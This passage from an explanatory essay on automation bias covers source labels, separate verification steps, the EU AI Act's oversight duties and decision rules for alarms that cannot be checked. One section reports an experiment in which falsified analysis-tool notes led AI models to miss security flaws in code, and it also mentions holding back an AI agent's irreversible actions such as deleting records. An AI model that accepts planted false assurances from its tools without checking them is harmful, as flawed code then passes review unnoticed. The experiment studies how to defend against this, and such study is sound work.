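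The program that gives an answer often also selects the passages quoted to support it. If it searched for the wrong company or missed a later correction, the quotations may fully support the wrong answer. Reading only those quotations saves time but makes the check less independent, so an occasional separate search is still worthwhile.

### Labels for source and age

For some advice, a label showing its source would help operators more than an explanation. If a controller's screen marked an altitude as coming from the aircraft's own transponder, the controller could see at once that it couldn't settle a disagreement between the aircraft's altimeters. The French air navigation service relies on controllers to remember this.

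It is less clear whether people would use such labels. The citations in the experiment above gave people something to open and read, whereas a label may be only a reminder to be careful. Jain and colleagues labelled each AI verdict as possibly incorrect, and people still followed wrong ones. At sea, the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver displayed "DR" for more than 33 hours, and a radar on the *Marco Polo* showed "Dead Reckoned" under the coordinates. At Minab, commanders reportedly saw warnings that target records were years old and approved the targets anyway.

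In these cases, the operator had to work out what the label implied. A display could show more of this directly. An old altitude could appear with an estimate of how far the aircraft may have climbed or descended since. An electronic chart on dead reckoning could draw a circle around the ship that grew by half a mile every hour, or faster in strong currents. The circle would eventually cover the shoals near the route, which is harder to overlook than a two-letter label. None of the experiments described here tested such displays or varied the age of the advice, so the benefit of these displays remains a reasonable guess. Too many labels would create clutter, and operators would learn to ignore them, as they do frequent false alarms.

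### Checking as a separate step

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested four measures on AI models instead of people: framing, source labels, deciding first and separate verification. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code, with notes from an analysis tool. The researchers falsified some of the notes. A false assurance reported a safety check that the flawed code lacked, and a false alarm reported a check as missing when the code had one.

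The models were generally more likely to dispute alarms than assurances. One of them, deepseek-chat, disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers but the false assurance in only 28%. Its detection of real flaws fell from 75% with true notes to 64% with false assurances about the same code. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. A reviewer has less reason to look for a check when told it exists than when told it is missing.

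| Change to the review | Code used for the test | Accuracy of deepseek-chat on flawed code with false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | First set | Rose from 64% to 82% |
| Present assurances as claims to verify | New code | Rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | First set | No effect |
| Judge the code before seeing the notes | Development set | Rose by about 5 points |
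| Check each note separately and remove refuted ones | Development set | Rose by about 6 points |
| Check each note separately and show refuted ones | Development set | Rose from 59% to 72% |
| Check each note separately and show refuted ones | New code | Rose from 54% to 66% |

The first two rows show a promising measure that then failed. Liu and Gao had picked it as the best of four methods using the same code on which they measured its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. After that failure, they chose the method and the hypothesis before running the last test. A second model gained only six points from separate checking, which could be chance.

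Source labels failed even though the line printed beside a false note contradicted it. The model usually missed the contradiction, much as the students looked at the readings without taking them in. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, but it seldom did so while also judging the code.

A hospital or control room could copy this arrangement by giving one person the sole job of checking the advice against the raw data and reporting any contradictions to the person who decides. This extrapolates from software to people, and it adds work, because Liu and Gao's method doubled the number of requests to the model. The method also succeeded because the code was available and complete. Without it, the second request would have had nothing to check a false note against.

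### The legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these ideas legal requirements. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them for effective human oversight. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

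The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover targeting software.

Awareness is the weakest of these requirements. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning knew that the warning alone was not enough reason to do so, and the doctors in Pakistan had received 20 hours of training on AI. The power to override also does little for operators who can't tell when to use it.

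In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it can make a flawed system seem acceptable while shifting responsibility to the operator. He proposed requiring organizations to show evidence that their oversight works before they rely on it. If operators can't see a system's inputs, that would mean testing how many wrong outputs they catch, which might be almost none.

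The one concrete check in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This catches careless mistakes better than one reviewer would. But if both people compare the same blurred camera image with the same photograph, they may make the same mistake. Checking where the person was at the time would provide stronger evidence than a second look at the image.

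### When there is nothing to check against

Most of these measures get operators to put more effort into checking, but checking can expose an error only if the evidence doesn't contain the same error. If 40% of wrong advice comes from faults that also corrupt every source an operator can consult, even perfect checking will catch no more than 60% of the errors, and the other 40% will appear to be confirmed. For those cases, operators need a way to act safely without knowing whether the advice is right.

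One possibility is to fix the response in advance. Manzey and colleagues recommend that when an alarm can't be checked and a missed emergency would be much worse than a false alarm, operators should have binding orders to respond every time. They cite TCAS as an example. If missing a real emergency does harm $M$ and responding unnecessarily does harm $F$, responding is better whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds

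$$\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing an emergency and responding to a false alarm are equally harmful, operators should respond when the chance that an alarm is genuine is above 50%, as in the chemical plant experiment. If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, and operators should respond even if nine alarms in ten are false. Manzey and colleagues add that when most alarms are genuine and nobody can check them, there is little reason to leave the decision to a person rather than automate the response. Alarms that indicate how likely the danger is can also improve decisions when operators have no other information. But neither a fixed response nor a graded alarm protects against a broken sensor, so operators should not follow a rule to obey advice if they have reason to think its source has failed.

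Stopping is often the best choice for a process that can be paused. If shutting a pipeline for an inspection costs $1 million and would prevent $500 million of damage from a leak, the operator should stop whenever the chance of a leak is above one in 500, without waiting for proof. Enbridge's ten-minute rule followed this principle, and its great advantage was that nobody had to settle the question of column separation before stopping. Someone who supervises an AI agent can similarly hold back actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, or let the agent work on a copy of the data until a person has independent evidence that the result is right.

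Slowing down reduces the damage from a grounding and gives the crew more time to measure the depth or find land on the radar, but it can leave the ship further off course if they don't use that time to look for new evidence. In a sideways current of half a knot, a ship covering 34 miles at 17 knots drifts one mile off course. At half that speed, the trip takes twice as long and the ship drifts two miles.

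A wider safety margin has to cover the largest plausible error, and a growing error may eventually exceed it. The *Marco Polo*'s route passed 0.8 miles from Hanö, and its position error was growing by 1.2 to 1.5 miles an hour. The error would have exceeded that margin in 32 to 40 minutes, but the ferry continued for about two hours after it turned north. A crew on dead reckoning could use a pessimistic estimate of the drift to calculate when the margin would run out, and turn towards open water or stop if they had no better position by then.

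Aircraft can't stop, and their instrument errors can be very large. F-HJAV was about 6,000 feet lower than its display showed when the pilots thought they had levelled off, so an extra 1,000 feet would not have protected them. A crew in that position can stay high, or climb if the aircraft is flying safely, and ask controllers to keep other traffic away horizontally while they look for a satellite altitude reading or clear weather. If the airspeed reading has failed as well, pilots can set a known combination of engine power and nose angle that keeps the aircraft within a safe speed range.
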